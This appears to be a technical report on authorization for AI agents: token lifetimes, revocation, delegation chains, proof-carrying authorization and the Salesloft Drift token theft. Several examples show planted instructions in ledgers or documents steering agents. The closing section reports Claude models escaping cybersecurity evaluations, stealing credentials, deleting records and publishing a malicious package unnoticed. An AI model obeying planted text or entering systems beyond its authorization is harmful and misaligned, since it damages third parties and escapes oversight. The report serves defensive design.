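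The last scenario is narrower than the story of the queued trade. The test handed the old approval straight to a local gateway after the epoch had changed, without a queue or worker. The simulated broker also never delayed an acknowledgement, retried an order or left its outcome uncertain, which is when a stale order is most likely to get through. Shajari wrote both the system and its tests, and has applied for patents on related ideas. The results show that the software follows its design in one trading domain, but not how often it would make the right decision in a real firm or whether it works in other domains.

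Shajari also timed the software. Comparing two epochs took 0.08 microseconds on average, and recalculating permissions after a material change took 3.6 microseconds. These measurements used an example from security operations rather than the trading system, and they exclude networks, databases and the collection of evidence. The comparison itself seems to take almost no time. The main difficulty is likely to be getting the current epoch to every enforcement point on time.

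### Three ways to end a stale authorization

An organisation can let a permission expire quickly, tell services when it ends, or ask for a new decision before every action.

The simplest way to recheck permission is to give tokens short lifetimes. A server issues a token that works for, say, five minutes, and the agent has to return for another. This helps only if the server decides at each renewal whether the agent should still have the permission. If it checks only that the agent still exists, the agent can keep renewing an unjustified permission.

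Revocation signals are meant to end a permission before it expires. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, maintains the Shared Signals Framework, which specifies how one service sends security events to another. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events about access already in use, such as a revoked session or a changed credential. When the retailer's identity service revokes the agent's session, it could send such an event to the gateway, which would close the connection. Shajari describes CAEP as a way for cooperating services to reduce access. A service that doesn't subscribe to the events, or misses one, will keep accepting the token until it expires, so signals work best with fairly short token lifetimes.

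The third method checks permission before each action. In their review of agent authorization, Surapani and colleagues argue for checking every tool call, including calls that only read, because a tool call is where a model's plan first affects something outside the model. The idea comes from complete mediation, an old security principle that a system should check every access when it happens rather than rely on a broad credential from the start of a session.

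The difference between the methods is easiest to see by counting the calls an agent can make after it should have lost permission. Let $r$ be the number of calls per second, $L$ the lifetime of the token, and $a$ the token's age when the permission should end. With expiry alone, the token keeps working for the rest of its life, and the number of exposed calls is

$$N = r\,(L - a).$$

If a revocation signal takes effect after a delay $d$, the exposure ends at whichever comes first, the signal or the expiry:

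$$N = r \cdot \min(d,\; L - a).$$

Suppose a hypothetical agent makes two calls a second with a 60-minute token, and its permission should end just after the server issues the token. Then $a$ is close to zero, and the agent can make up to $2 \times 3600 = 7200$ more calls. If the change is equally likely at any point in the token's life, the average is 3,600. A revocation signal that takes effect in 30 seconds reduces the number of further calls to $2 \times 30 = 60$.

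When the system makes a fresh decision for each action, it can miss a change only between the decision and the action's effect. If that gap is 50 milliseconds and the agent makes two calls per second, the expected number of exposed calls per change is $2 \times 0.05 = 0.1$, so about one change in ten would come after a call was approved but before it took effect.

| Method | Decisions per agent per hour | Exposed calls, worst case or average | Main weakness |
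|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | 1 | Up to 7,200 | Long exposure |
| 30-second token | 120 | Up to 60 | Frequent renewals |
| 60-minute token with a 30-second signal | 1, plus any signals | About 60 | Services may miss the signal |
| Fresh decision for each action | 7,200 | 0.1 on average | Every call depends on the decision service |

These figures assume that somebody notices the change immediately. If the backup fails silently and the retailer takes ten minutes to notice, the agent can make 1,200 calls even if each one gets a fresh decision, because every decision uses the same outdated information. A 30-second token has the same problem when a server renews it automatically. An expiry time protects against unnoticed changes only if renewal requires somebody to recheck the facts.

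The number of calls is also a crude measure of harm, because sixty reads of the stock level may do no harm and a single call can delete the column. The retailer could therefore rely on short-lived tokens and revocation signals for reads, and check permission again only before commands that alter the table.

### Decisions that depend on the whole task

An agent may have good reason to read the company's accounts and to write to a supplier's support desk. If it does both in the same task, it can leak the accounts, even though a check on either action alone would allow that action. According to Surapani and colleagues, the main unsolved problems in their field are run-time enforcement and limits on this accumulation of allowed actions.

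Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes a design from the network company Cloudflare in which each access decision depends on the agent's identity, its task, and what the task has already touched. When a task starts, the system permits only what is allowed by both an approved template and the authority of the person starting the task. These permissions are the task's ceiling, and what happens during the task can only remove them. Silverlock calls the mechanism that removes them the Trust Ratchet.

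Silverlock's example is an agent that checks a company's accounts each night.

1. The agent receives a ceiling that lasts ten minutes. It covers a settlement report from a payment processor, two ledgers, a supplier's support desk, and one message to the finance team.
2. The agent requests the report. Policy classifies the report as protected, so the harness holds it back from the model.
3. The system removes access to the processor and the support desk. The harness stops any old work, the network closes the affected connections, and each component confirms the new state.
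4. Once every confirmation has arrived, the harness releases the report, and the agent goes on to read the ledgers.
5. One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so and the harness refuses. The network also refuses a direct connection.

The order of steps 3 and 4 avoids a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. If the model received the report first, it would briefly have both the protected data and an open route to the outside. If a confirmation is missing or late, the model doesn't get the report at all.

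The message to the finance team could leak data, so the design allows only statuses and totals in a fixed format, with no free text. Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak through a compromised destination, a format that allows too much, or a route outside the controls. The ratchet will also block some harmless work when its categories are coarse. Silverlock reports no tests of this architecture, so how often it would block useful work is unknown.

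The design responds partly to Google's Beyond Zero, a May 2026 proposal by Valente and Zalewski. According to Silverlock, Beyond Zero also makes the decision for each action rather than for each application, but it uses a reasoning engine for each decision. Silverlock regards the two approaches as compatible, because a lower ceiling leaves the engine with less to judge. A reasoning engine might handle situations that no rule covers. However, if it infers an agent's intent from text that an attacker can influence, the attacker may influence the decision too. A list of removed permissions is less flexible, but an operator can inspect and test it in advance.

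Unlike the ratchet, ACCA lets permissions recover. In Shajari's test, the trading agent regained its earlier limits when the market returned to normal. Under the Agent Access Model, a removed permission can return only in a new task, and even a person can't restore it during the current one.

This difference makes sense because the systems respond to different things. A market can calm down, and a backup can start working again. But once a model has read the company's accounts, no change in its surroundings can undo that, so the reason for the restriction lasts as long as the model's context does. An organisation could use both rules. The retailer's agent might regain permission to delete columns when the backup works again, but lose its outside connections for the rest of any task in which it has read customer data.

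Permissions that recover can switch on and off repeatedly if the evidence hovers around a threshold, so Shajari suggests making recovery slower than withdrawal. An agent could otherwise bypass the ratchet by starting a new task and taking the protected data along, so Silverlock requires any data passed to a new task to keep a classification at least as strict as before, unless an authorized step lowers it.

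### Proving that a request met the policy

In the designs described so far, the enforcement point either relies on a decision service or looks up the facts itself. In proof-carrying authorization, the requester instead supplies a proof that its request satisfies the policy, and the enforcement point only has to verify the proof.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, do this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the private facts behind it. Suppose a supplier's agent wants to order goods from the retailer, whose policy requires a spending limit above the price. The agent could prove that its limit is high enough without disclosing it. The public part of the proof is

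$$x = (id,\; h_q,\; h_c,\; pid,\; n,\; t),$$

where $id$ identifies the agent, $h_q$ is a digest of the request, $h_c$ is a digest of the context, $pid$ is the version of the policy, $n$ is a number for one use only, and $t$ is a time. The agent proves that it knows the secret behind $id$, that its request and context match the two digests, and that its private attributes satisfy the policy. With $\pi$ as the proof and $N$ as the set of numbers already used, the gateway accepts if

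$$\mathrm{Verify}(x, \pi) = 1 \;\wedge\; \mathrm{Fresh}(n, t, N) = 1.$$

The second condition fails if someone has used the number before or the time falls outside the permitted window. An attacker also can't attach the proof to a different order, because a different order has a different digest.

The prototype does less than this. It ties a proof to a whole plan rather than to each request, and it leaves out the context digest and an explicit policy version. Without the digest, the proof doesn't show whether the agent is in test or production.

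In 20 runs on a desktop computer, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández found that creating a proof took 352 milliseconds on average and verifying it took 309, after 62 milliseconds of preparation. The proof took up only 805 bytes. The times include starting a command-line program each time, so a service that stays running might be much faster. As measured, the three steps take about 0.7 seconds in total, which is too slow for an agent that makes two calls a second and needs a proof for each. Using one proof for a whole plan would be fast enough, but it would leave more time for the facts to change.

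A valid proof also leaves a gap between check and use, because it shows only that a particular request met the policy when the proof was made. The context may change afterwards, or the harness may carry out a different request. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández acknowledge both problems and suggest adding trusted evidence from the moment of execution, such as attestation. Including the current authority epoch in the public part of the proof might help with the first problem, because the gateway could then reject proofs from earlier epochs.

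For the retailer's own agent, an ordinary decision service is simpler, since the retailer has little to hide from it. Proofs make more sense between organisations that don't want to show each other their data. Even then, a proof shows only that an order complies with the policy, so an order that the policy wrongly allows will still pass.

### Delays and outages

Making a fresh decision for every action delays each one. If each decision took 20 milliseconds, 7,200 of them would take 144 seconds, or 4% of an hour. These figures are again illustrative, but a delay this small would probably be tolerable in many cases. Lilienthal and Hong measured an average of 1.7 seconds between the two tool calls they studied, mostly because the model was interpreting the first result. Another 20 milliseconds would lengthen that gap by about 1%.

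The Trust Ratchet could be slower because it waits for every component to confirm a change. If the system can't classify a response until it has read the content, it also has to hold back the whole response, so the agent can't start on the first part while the rest arrives.

An outage of the decision service is more serious. The enforcement point can then either refuse requests (failing closed) or let them through (failing open). Silverlock requires the shared control system to fail closed. Otherwise, an attacker could turn off the checks by taking the service offline.

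As a compromise, Shajari lets an enforcement point keep a copy of the current epoch and rely on it for a limited time, after which it must refuse the action or obtain a complete new decision. This creates the same kind of exposure as before. If the copy is valid for 30 seconds, an agent making two calls a second can make 60 calls on an outdated epoch. The retailer might accept this for reading stock levels but not for deleting columns.

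Refusing every command also has risks. Suppose the service fails while the retailer's agent is halfway through moving delivery dates to the new column. The gateway blocks the next command, leaving half of the orders with dates in the old column and half with dates in the new one. To fail closed safely, the retailer would have to design the change so that it can stop after any step, or approve in advance a way to undo it. Neither Silverlock nor Shajari tests what happens to unfinished work in an outage.

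### Approvals from people

For risky actions, a person often makes the fresh decision, which works only if they consider each request. If an agent makes 7,200 calls an hour and 1% of them need approval, someone will face 72 requests an hour. Most will be harmless, so the person will probably start approving them without reading them. Silverlock compares this with Windows User Account Control, which asked people to confirm so many actions that they stopped paying attention. The comparison is persuasive, but Silverlock gives no measurements of how quickly people stop reading or how many harmful requests they then approve.

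Silverlock's remedy is to ask people for approval only when somebody creates or changes a task template, or when an agent wants to take a high-risk action that its ceiling allows. The agent may take any other action within its ceiling without approval, and the system automatically refuses anything outside it. Approval for a high-risk action specifies a resource, a scope and an expiry time.

Much of the human work then moves to reviewing templates. If many successful runs never used a permission, the system proposes removing it. If the same refusal keeps causing legitimate work to fail, the system proposes adding a permission. A policy owner decides whether to accept each proposal, and any change applies only to later tasks. The records need careful reading because an unused permission may be there for rare emergencies, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

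A carefully considered approval can still cause harm if the agent reuses it. Suppose the head of operations approves the deletion of the old delivery column, and the system records only "may delete a column". The agent could then delete a different one. ACCA's design prevents this by tying the approval to the exact request. If $m_q$ contains the action, the resource, the parameters and the environment, the approval includes

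$$d_q = \mathrm{Hash}(\mathrm{Canonicalize}(m_q)).$$

The enforcement point computes the digest again from the command it is about to run and refuses to run it if the two digests differ. An approval for the test copy would then fail in production, even for an identical command, because the environment is part of $m_q$. Shajari has designed this mechanism but not built it in general form. The Agent Access Model similarly fixes the complete request before the decision and then carries out that same request.

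The digest alone doesn't stop the agent from using an approval twice for the same command. Repeating a command to delete a column does nothing, but the agent might pay an invoice twice. A single-use number like the one in the zero-knowledge scheme would prevent this, as long as the enforcement point keeps a reliable record of the numbers it has accepted.

Reuse of permission decisions between people is harder to prevent. In one of Silverlock's examples, Alice and Bob use the same agent, but only Alice is allowed to see revenue figures. If the agent saves an answer it prepared for Alice and later gives it to Bob, it has applied Alice's permission to Bob. Checking Bob's permission when he asks doesn't help unless the system also knows which data went into the saved answer. Silverlock suggests labelling each piece of data with the authority under which the agent obtained it, but identifies no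 widely used system that maintains such labels from retrieval to the final answer. Without such labels, an organisation can run the agent separately for each person or restrict a shared agent to data that all its users are allowed to see, though both options make the agent less useful.

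## Transferring credentials between agents and environments

Suppose the retailer's agent has moved the delivery dates to a new column, and a second agent must check that column. The quickest way to give the second agent access is to paste the first agent's database key into the second agent's instructions. The second agent can then delete columns, although it only needs to read one. The database log shows the same account for both agents, so nobody can tell afterwards which of them changed a row. The key also works for any program that has it, on any machine, and at every service that accepts it, possibly including the production database.

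A static API key is a bearer credential, so anyone who has it can use it. Surapani and colleagues point out that a service receiving such a key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised program using the same key.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, an intruder used stolen bearer tokens to take data from many companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that the sales software company Salesloft makes for company websites. Drift connects to a customer's other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. Many of these connections use OAuth, a standard that lets one application act in another with a token instead of the user's password.

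Mandiant, Google's incident response business, found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's code repositories between March and June 2025, then reached Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens, according to a summary in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that the intruder used the tokens from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August, exporting large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts and searching it for more credentials. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

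The intruder's tokens were genuine and worked from machines that had nothing to do with Drift, so the intruder didn't have to trick the chat agent or find a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Salesloft later told its partners that real Drift traffic comes only from a known list of network addresses, and that they should treat any successful connection from elsewhere as suspect. Checking addresses against that list could have kept the intruder out, but logins to the affected accounts didn't require it.

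The theft also shows how a shared credential obscures who acted. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to look for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user". Both the chat agent and the intruder appeared under this account, so investigators had to tell them apart by network address, software and behaviour.

Cloudflare (2025) describes the theft from a victim's side. The company used Drift to let website visitors contact it. The intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and copied the text of its support cases on 17 August, in just over three minutes. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens three days later, and Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August. When Cloudflare searched the stolen text, it found 104 of its API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

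Those 104 tokens were in ordinary text, which agents constantly pass to one another. If the retailer's agent reads a ticket containing a password and passes its whole conversation to the checking agent, it transfers the password too. No rule about tokens prevents this, so the harness would have to look for secrets in the text and remove them.

The type of credential determined how easily it could be withdrawn. Salesloft invalidated the affected OAuth tokens centrally by replacing its own client keys, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke each key themselves at the other service. Scope also limited some of the damage. The intruder used tokens for Drift's email product to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, but Larsen and colleagues say the intruder could access only accounts specifically connected to Drift.

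### Exchanging a token instead of copying it

OAuth token exchange lets an agent trade one token for another that suits the next step. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, defined it in RFC 8693, published in January 2020. The retailer could use it as follows.

1. The developer logs in and permits the migration agent, the one moving the dates, to work on the test copy. The retailer's login server gives the agent a token for this.
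2. The migration agent obtains a handover token meant only for the checking agent, and sends it along with the task. The database would refuse this token.
3. The checking agent sends the login server an exchange request. It includes the handover token as the `subject_token`, its own credential as the `actor_token`, and the database and permission it wants.
4. The server verifies both tokens, checks that this agent may act for this developer, and decides how much of the request to grant.
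5. The server signs a new token and returns it.
6. The checking agent presents the new token to the test database, which verifies it before answering.

The new token might contain these fields:

```json
{
  "iss": "retailer-login",
  "sub": "developer-17",
  "act": {
    "sub": "checking-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "migration-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "orders-db-test",
  "scope": "orders.read",
  "exp": 1791367500
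}
```

The issuer, `iss`, is the server that signed the token. The subject, `sub`, is the developer on whose behalf the agents act. The outer `act` field identifies the current actor, and the nested one identifies the agent that handed over the work. The audience, `aud`, is the service that should accept the token. The scope allows only reading orders. The expiry, `exp`, is in seconds since 1970 and here means 10:05 UTC on 7 October 2026.

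RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the new token contains only the developer's identity. The database then can't detect that an agent is involved, so the retailer would normally want the `act` field.

The standard defines the messages and leaves most of the policy to the login server. It doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one, or to become invalid when the old one does. If the retailer revokes the migration agent's token, the checking agent's token keeps working until it expires, unless the retailer has built a way to pass on the revocation.

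The nested `act` field also doesn't affect access decisions. Under RFC 8693, a service bases those decisions on the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as information only. The database could therefore record that the migration agent was involved, but a compromise of that agent wouldn't make it refuse the checking agent's token.

### A test token at the production database

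Now suppose the team changes the connection setting at 10:02, and the checking agent presents the same token to production.

| Field | In the token | What production requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iss` | retailer-login | retailer-login | Pass |
| `exp` | 10:05 | Later than 10:02 | Pass |
| `scope` | orders.read | orders.read | Pass |
| `aud` | orders-db-test | orders-db-production | Fail |

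Production rejects the token because of the `aud` field. This audience restriction works only if the two databases have different audience names and production checks the field. If the retailer had called both databases "orders", the token would have passed. A separate login server for each environment would add another barrier, since production wouldn't accept the test server's signature.

After the refusal, the agent can ask the login server for a token with production as its audience. The server then has to make a new decision, and the retailer's policy should require approval from operations. If the server instead issues the token automatically because it recognises the agent, the audience field has only added an extra step.

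Audience restriction also helps when a service is malicious. If the checking agent sends its token to a malicious tool, the tool can't use that token at the database. Audience restriction would not have helped against the Drift intruder, who used Salesforce tokens at Salesforce.

### Binding a token to its holder

A thief can't use a stolen token if the service also requires proof that the sender holds a key the thief doesn't have. OAuth has two common ways to do this.

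Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) requires a signed statement with each request. The checking agent's harness creates a private key and a matching public key, and the login server puts a digest of the public key into the token. For each request, the harness uses the private key to sign a statement containing the request's type and address, the time, a digest of the token and a unique identifier. The database checks the signature with the public key, and checks the public key against the digest in the token. Someone who copies only the token can't produce the signature without the private key.

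Mutual TLS can tie a token to a client through the encrypted connection. Normally only the server presents a certificate when a connection opens, but with mutual TLS the client also presents one and proves that it has the matching private key. The token contains a digest of the client's certificate, so the database refuses the token on a connection opened with a different certificate.

Either method would have stopped a thief who had only Drift's tokens. But this intruder was inside Drift's cloud environment and could have copied the private keys too if they had been stored next to the tokens. A key held in protected hardware is much harder to copy, though an intruder who controls the machine may still be able to use it there. Restricting connections to Drift's known addresses might have been easier, and Cloudflare recommends both address restrictions and session binding for connections with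 outside companies. Short-lived access tokens alone might not have helped much, because the intruder also stole the refresh tokens used to get new ones.

Holder binding establishes which program is making a request, but Surapani and colleagues note that proof of possession doesn't show whether the model chose the tool for an authorised purpose. For example, an agent that follows a planted instruction still signs the harmful request with the correct key.

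### Keeping the secret outside the agent

The retailer can also keep the secret from the agent. The agent sends its command without a credential to a proxy outside its sandbox. The proxy identifies the agent and task, checks the destination and the command, adds the real credential, and forwards the request. It can also remove any secret that the database repeats in its response. An attacker who gets the model to print everything in its context then doesn't obtain the database key.

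The agent must still identify itself to the proxy, which seems to require a credential it does not yet have. Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox. They propose giving the running program an identity that proves only what it is, and granting authority for an action only after evaluating the user, the policy and the request. An attacker who stole the program's identity would then still lack the authority to delete a column.

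A proxy doesn't prevent misuse by an agent that has permission. If a planted instruction leads the agent to request customer data, and the policy allows the request, the proxy will add the key. A proxy also concentrates secrets in one place. Drift's cloud environment held tokens for many customers, so one intrusion could affect hundreds of them. A proxy that obtains a short-lived token for each request, rather than storing long-lived keys, would give an intruder less to steal.

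Proxies make it easy to move an agent between environments. The retailer can run one proxy in test and another in production, each with its own secret, so that no credential has to move with the agent. But the agent's commands look the same in both places, so moving it could silently replace a test key with a production key. The production proxy therefore needs a separate record of who authorised the agent to work there.

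### Narrowing permission at each handover

When the developer authorises one agent and that agent passes work to another, they form a delegation chain. A useful rule for such a chain is that a new holder should receive no more than the overlap between what the previous holder had and what the new task needs. If $P_k$ is the set of permissions at step $k$, and $N_{k+1}$ is the set needed for the next task, then

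$$P_{k+1} \subseteq P_k \cap N_{k+1}.$$

Suppose the developer has permission to read and alter orders and to read billing records. She lets the migration agent read and alter orders. The checking agent then requests permission to read both orders and billing records, to check whether the billing system can still find the delivery dates. It gets permission to read only orders, because the migration agent never had access to billing records and so can't pass it on. If the check needs billing data, someone has to ask the developer for access.

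Both parts of the overlap are necessary. Without $P_k$, an agent could gain power by delegating to a helper. $P_k$ alone would keep permissions from growing, but a helper that only reads one column would still inherit the power to delete it.

Working out which permissions a task needs is the harder part. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "triage these tickets", a goal that a database can't check a command against. They propose turning such requests into an authorization envelope, which records the permitted operations, objects, recipients, time window and number of further handovers. Ordinary OAuth scopes are too coarse for this because a scope such as `files.read` doesn't specify which files or for what purpose. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token carry more detail, such as one table and one column, but someone still has to translate the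 request into those details. If the model does this itself, a planted instruction could cause it to ask for too much, though never for more than the previous holder had.

Some tokens let a holder narrow them without contacting the login server. Macaroons, which Surapani and colleagues discuss, carry a list of restrictions called caveats. Let $K$ be a secret key known to the database, $id$ the token's identifier, and $c_1, c_2, \ldots$ the caveats. The signature starts from the key and changes with every caveat:

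$$\sigma_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, id), \qquad \sigma_j = \mathrm{HMAC}(\sigma_{j-1}, c_j).$$

HMAC is a digest that depends on both a key and the text. The migration agent can take a token with signature $\sigma_1$, add the caveat "read only", compute $\sigma_2$, and pass on the result. The checking agent can add another caveat in the same way, but it can't remove "read only", because that would require $\sigma_1$, which nobody can feasibly work out from $\sigma_2$. The database repeats the calculation from $K$ and then tests each caveat.

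This is fast, and a subagent doesn't need an account at the login server. But the caveats help only if the database can interpret them, and the login server has no record of the handover.

### When another agent in the chain is compromised

Narrowing sets the limits at the moment of handover. An agent may get into trouble later, while everyone else in the chain still holds valid credentials. *Agent-ZTA* addresses this by separating the most an agent may do through a particular chain, $D$, from what it may do now, $E(t)$. Simplifying the notation,

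$$E(t) = D \cap C(t) \cap K(t).$$

$D$ comes from the overlap of all permissions along the chain. $C(t)$ is what the current containment mode allows. $K(t)$ is what policy allows given the condition of the agent and of the relevant agents above it. Because the rule only takes intersections, no security report can raise an agent's permissions above $D$, and an agent can recover lost permissions only up to that limit.

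The system records each agent's condition as normal, degraded, compromised or unavailable. A separate monitor must detect and report problems. Policy then determines which other agents and actions each report affects.

The paper gives an example in which a user delegates to agent A, A delegates to B, and B delegates to C. Agent C may read and write one resource. Under the policy, A's condition matters for writing but not for reading.

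| What happens | What C may do |
|---|---|
| All agents are normal | Read and write |
| A becomes degraded | Read only |
| The record of A's condition is missing or out of date | No writing |
| C takes in untrusted content | No writing on this branch |
| An agent outside the chain becomes degraded | No change |
| C asks to write something outside its original scope | Refused in every case |

When A is degraded, the restriction also applies to the agents below it in the chain, including C, even though C's credentials haven't changed. When C takes in untrusted content, policy also requires a new check of B's work on that branch, because B may be about to rely on what C tells it. B's unrelated tasks continue as before.

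The untrusted content also puts the branch into what the paper calls jail mode. A jailed branch might still be able to read approved diagnostic material but not write, publish or delegate. Jail mode removes permissions but doesn't isolate the running program; isolation would require a sandbox. There is also a milder restricted mode.

For the retailer, this would fill the gap left by the nested `act` field. If a monitor found that someone had taken over the migration agent, the system could block the checking agent's writes without waiting for its token to expire. The database would need a trusted record of the chain and current reports about every relevant agent, since the token provides neither.

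*Agent-ZTA* contains no experiment. The table's results follow from the rules and the assumed policy, so they don't show how many attacks the system would contain or how much useful work it would block. The paper leaves detection to other systems and doesn't claim to cancel actions already under way. It acknowledges that refusing requests when a record is missing can make a system less available. This could be a serious problem in a long chain, because each relevant agent adds another record that might be late. As the paper notes, it is still an open question whether the approach does better than a well-configured system that already considers the chain.

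### Keeping the chain in the authorization system

Ibrahim and Li's compositional framework, published in June 2026, stores delegations in the authorization system rather than in a series of tokens. It represents users, agents, resources and permissions as a graph. A delegation is an arrow from a user to an agent, or from one agent to another, and it can carry conditions such as an expiry time or a region. The framework can be added to an existing permission system without rewriting its rules for human users.

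An agent gets access only if it can be reached by delegation from a user who has the permission, and only if it has an active session in the right scope, such as a project. For example, Bob is allowed to view an engineering folder and delegates to an agent for an hour. The agent has a session in the engineering scope, so it can view the folder. When the hour ends or someone removes the session, the agent loses access at the next check.

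Ibrahim and Li prove that this holds in general. Suppose agent $a$ has permission $r$ on object $o$. Then there is a human $u$ such that

$$u \text{ has } r \text{ on } o, \qquad u \leadsto^{+} a, \qquad \mathrm{Scoped}(a, o).$$

The symbol $\leadsto^{+}$ means that a chain of one or more valid delegations leads from the human to the agent, and $\mathrm{Scoped}$ means that the agent has a session in a matching scope. If a revocation leaves no human who meets all three conditions, the agent has no permission. The system looks up the chain at each permission check, so revoking a delegation near the top can cut off every agent below it without anyone finding and revoking their tokens.

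The proof leaves three gaps. First, the agent may keep its permission through another user's delegation after Bob withdraws his. Second, the query includes the agent and the resource but not the requesting user, so an agent that serves both Alice and Bob could apparently use Alice's permission for Bob's task unless the designer gives it separate identities. *Agent-ZTA* avoids this by tying each request to a specific chain. Third, the theorem doesn't guarantee that permissions shrink at each handover. Ibrahim and Li leave the ordering of scopes to the designer of each system and list a formal treatment as future work.

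They tested the framework's speed with synthetic permission data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. The largest of the 13 scenarios had 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 stored relations. They ran 1,000 operations in each scenario on an ordinary laptop processor. With the framework added, one operation in five was an update, such as a new delegation.

The median check took under 7 milliseconds in every scenario, at most about 1.3 times as long as without the framework. The mean rose more, to 2.2 times the original in the largest Drive scenario, so some checks were much slower than the median. Part of the difference may come from the updates, since the comparison runs had none. These delays seem small beside the time a model takes to choose its next step. The test used no working agents and no attacks, so its results are evidence only about speed.

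Their example of an attack shows how the two proposals could work together. Alice's planning agent asks one agent to read a design document and can ask another to change code. The document contains a hidden instruction to push the code to production. The reading agent can't do this because it has no access to the repository. But it might repeat the instruction in its summary, and the planning agent might then delegate the job to the coding agent. Every delegation would be valid, so the framework would allow the push. *Agent-ZTA* could restrict the planning agent's work on that branch if a monitor detected the instruction in time.

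### Standards and the boundary between organisations

Both proposals assume trusted records of who delegated to whom. Ibrahim and Li place theirs in one central trust domain, a group of systems under common control. But booking a delivery through an agent might involve the retailer, a supplier and a courier, each with its own login server and policies. Several standards bodies are working on parts of this problem.

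The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common interface between agents and tools, has the most concrete rules. Authorization is optional, but a server that uses it over the web is expected to follow OAuth 2.1. Under the protocol's June 2025 revision, the client must specify which server a token is for, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other recipient. A server also may not pass the client's token on to another service. These rules prevent the simple copying described at the start of the section. They don't specify how the next service should learn which user and agents are behind the request, and Ibrahim and Li note that OAuth 2.1 leaves the meaning of delegation and scope unchanged.

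An IETF working group on workload identity is defining how running programs prove their identity to one another across systems. The IETF's OAuth group is developing transaction tokens, which are short-lived and carry the original user's identity and the context of a request from service to service. Both were still drafts in early 2026. Transaction tokens are designed for use inside one trust domain, so the retailer's token would not extend beyond the retailer's own domain. Another OAuth draft lets one organisation's login server vouch for a request to another's, but the two must already trust each other. Surapani and colleagues describe a draft on agent authentication, AIMS, which treats agents as workloads with delegated authority and calls for systems to preserve the user's context for authorization and audit.

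In 2025, the OpenID Foundation published a white paper on identity management for agents. It analyses where OAuth can be extended and where OAuth falls short, but the paper isn't a standard that a company can implement. It leaves several problems for later work, including how to hand authority from agent to agent across organisations.

NIST opened a project on agent identity and authorization with a concept paper in February 2026. Current standards don't fully meet its October 2026 design tenets. The tenets describe what a good system should do, so a retailer and a supplier could both follow them and still each have tokens the other can't interpret.

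Surapani and colleagues list the questions that remain when a task crosses organisations. Suppose the retailer's agent asks the supplier's agent to send goods, and the supplier's agent books the courier.

The courier has to decide whose statement about the retailer's agent to believe. Verifiable credentials, a type of digital certificate, can carry such a statement between companies, but the courier still needs a reason to trust the issuer. It also has to learn quickly if the retailer withdraws the agent's permission, and no common rule sets how quickly. The companies' scopes may also differ. "Arrange delivery" at the retailer might correspond to several permissions at the courier, including one to change the delivery address, and somebody has to decide which of them the retailer meant to grant.

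Privacy limits how much of the chain each company should see. The courier may need to know that a responsible person approved the booking, but the supplier may not want to reveal which of its agents and employees were involved. Hiding them makes it harder to restrict the booking when one of those agents is compromised. If the goods go to the wrong address, each company has a log of its own part, and they may not have agreed whose evidence to use when deciding who pays.

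## Keeping an evaluation separate from real systems

Before giving its agent a production account, the retailer might want to know how much damage the agent could do if an attacker took control of it. It could hire an outside firm to build a simulated company network and ask the agent to break in. The firm can permit this attack because it owns everything in the simulation. If the agent gets out of the simulation and into a real company's network, it has no authorization there, even if it is following its instructions exactly, because the firm can't permit attacks on systems it doesn't own.

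An evaluation environment consists of the machines, network, data and instructions that an agent works with during a test. In 2026, agents got from these environments into real systems in three ways. Some used an internet connection that the testers believed was closed. Others used a connection that the testers had deliberately opened without stating its limits. One large group broke out of an environment that the testers had tried to seal.

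### A connection that the testers believed was closed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude entered the real systems of three organisations without permission.

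The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. The machines Claude used actually had a live internet connection, because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the environments, had misunderstood each other. Anthropic had also left out the classifiers that block hacking in its public products, to measure what the models could do without them.

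Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from a group of runs that the first search had missed. This brings the total to seven runs.

| Model | What happened | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Broke into third-party systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
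| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software | 15 real systems ran the package, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the fictional one | Broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that it was real |

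Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't the chance that an agent with an open connection will attack a stranger. Many of those runs may have had no working connection, or an easier way to reach the flag.

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed the attacks while they were happening, and neither did the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July. PyPI's security system removed the malicious package after about an hour, but Anthropic identified the run only when it read old transcripts. Each of the seven runs took 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene.

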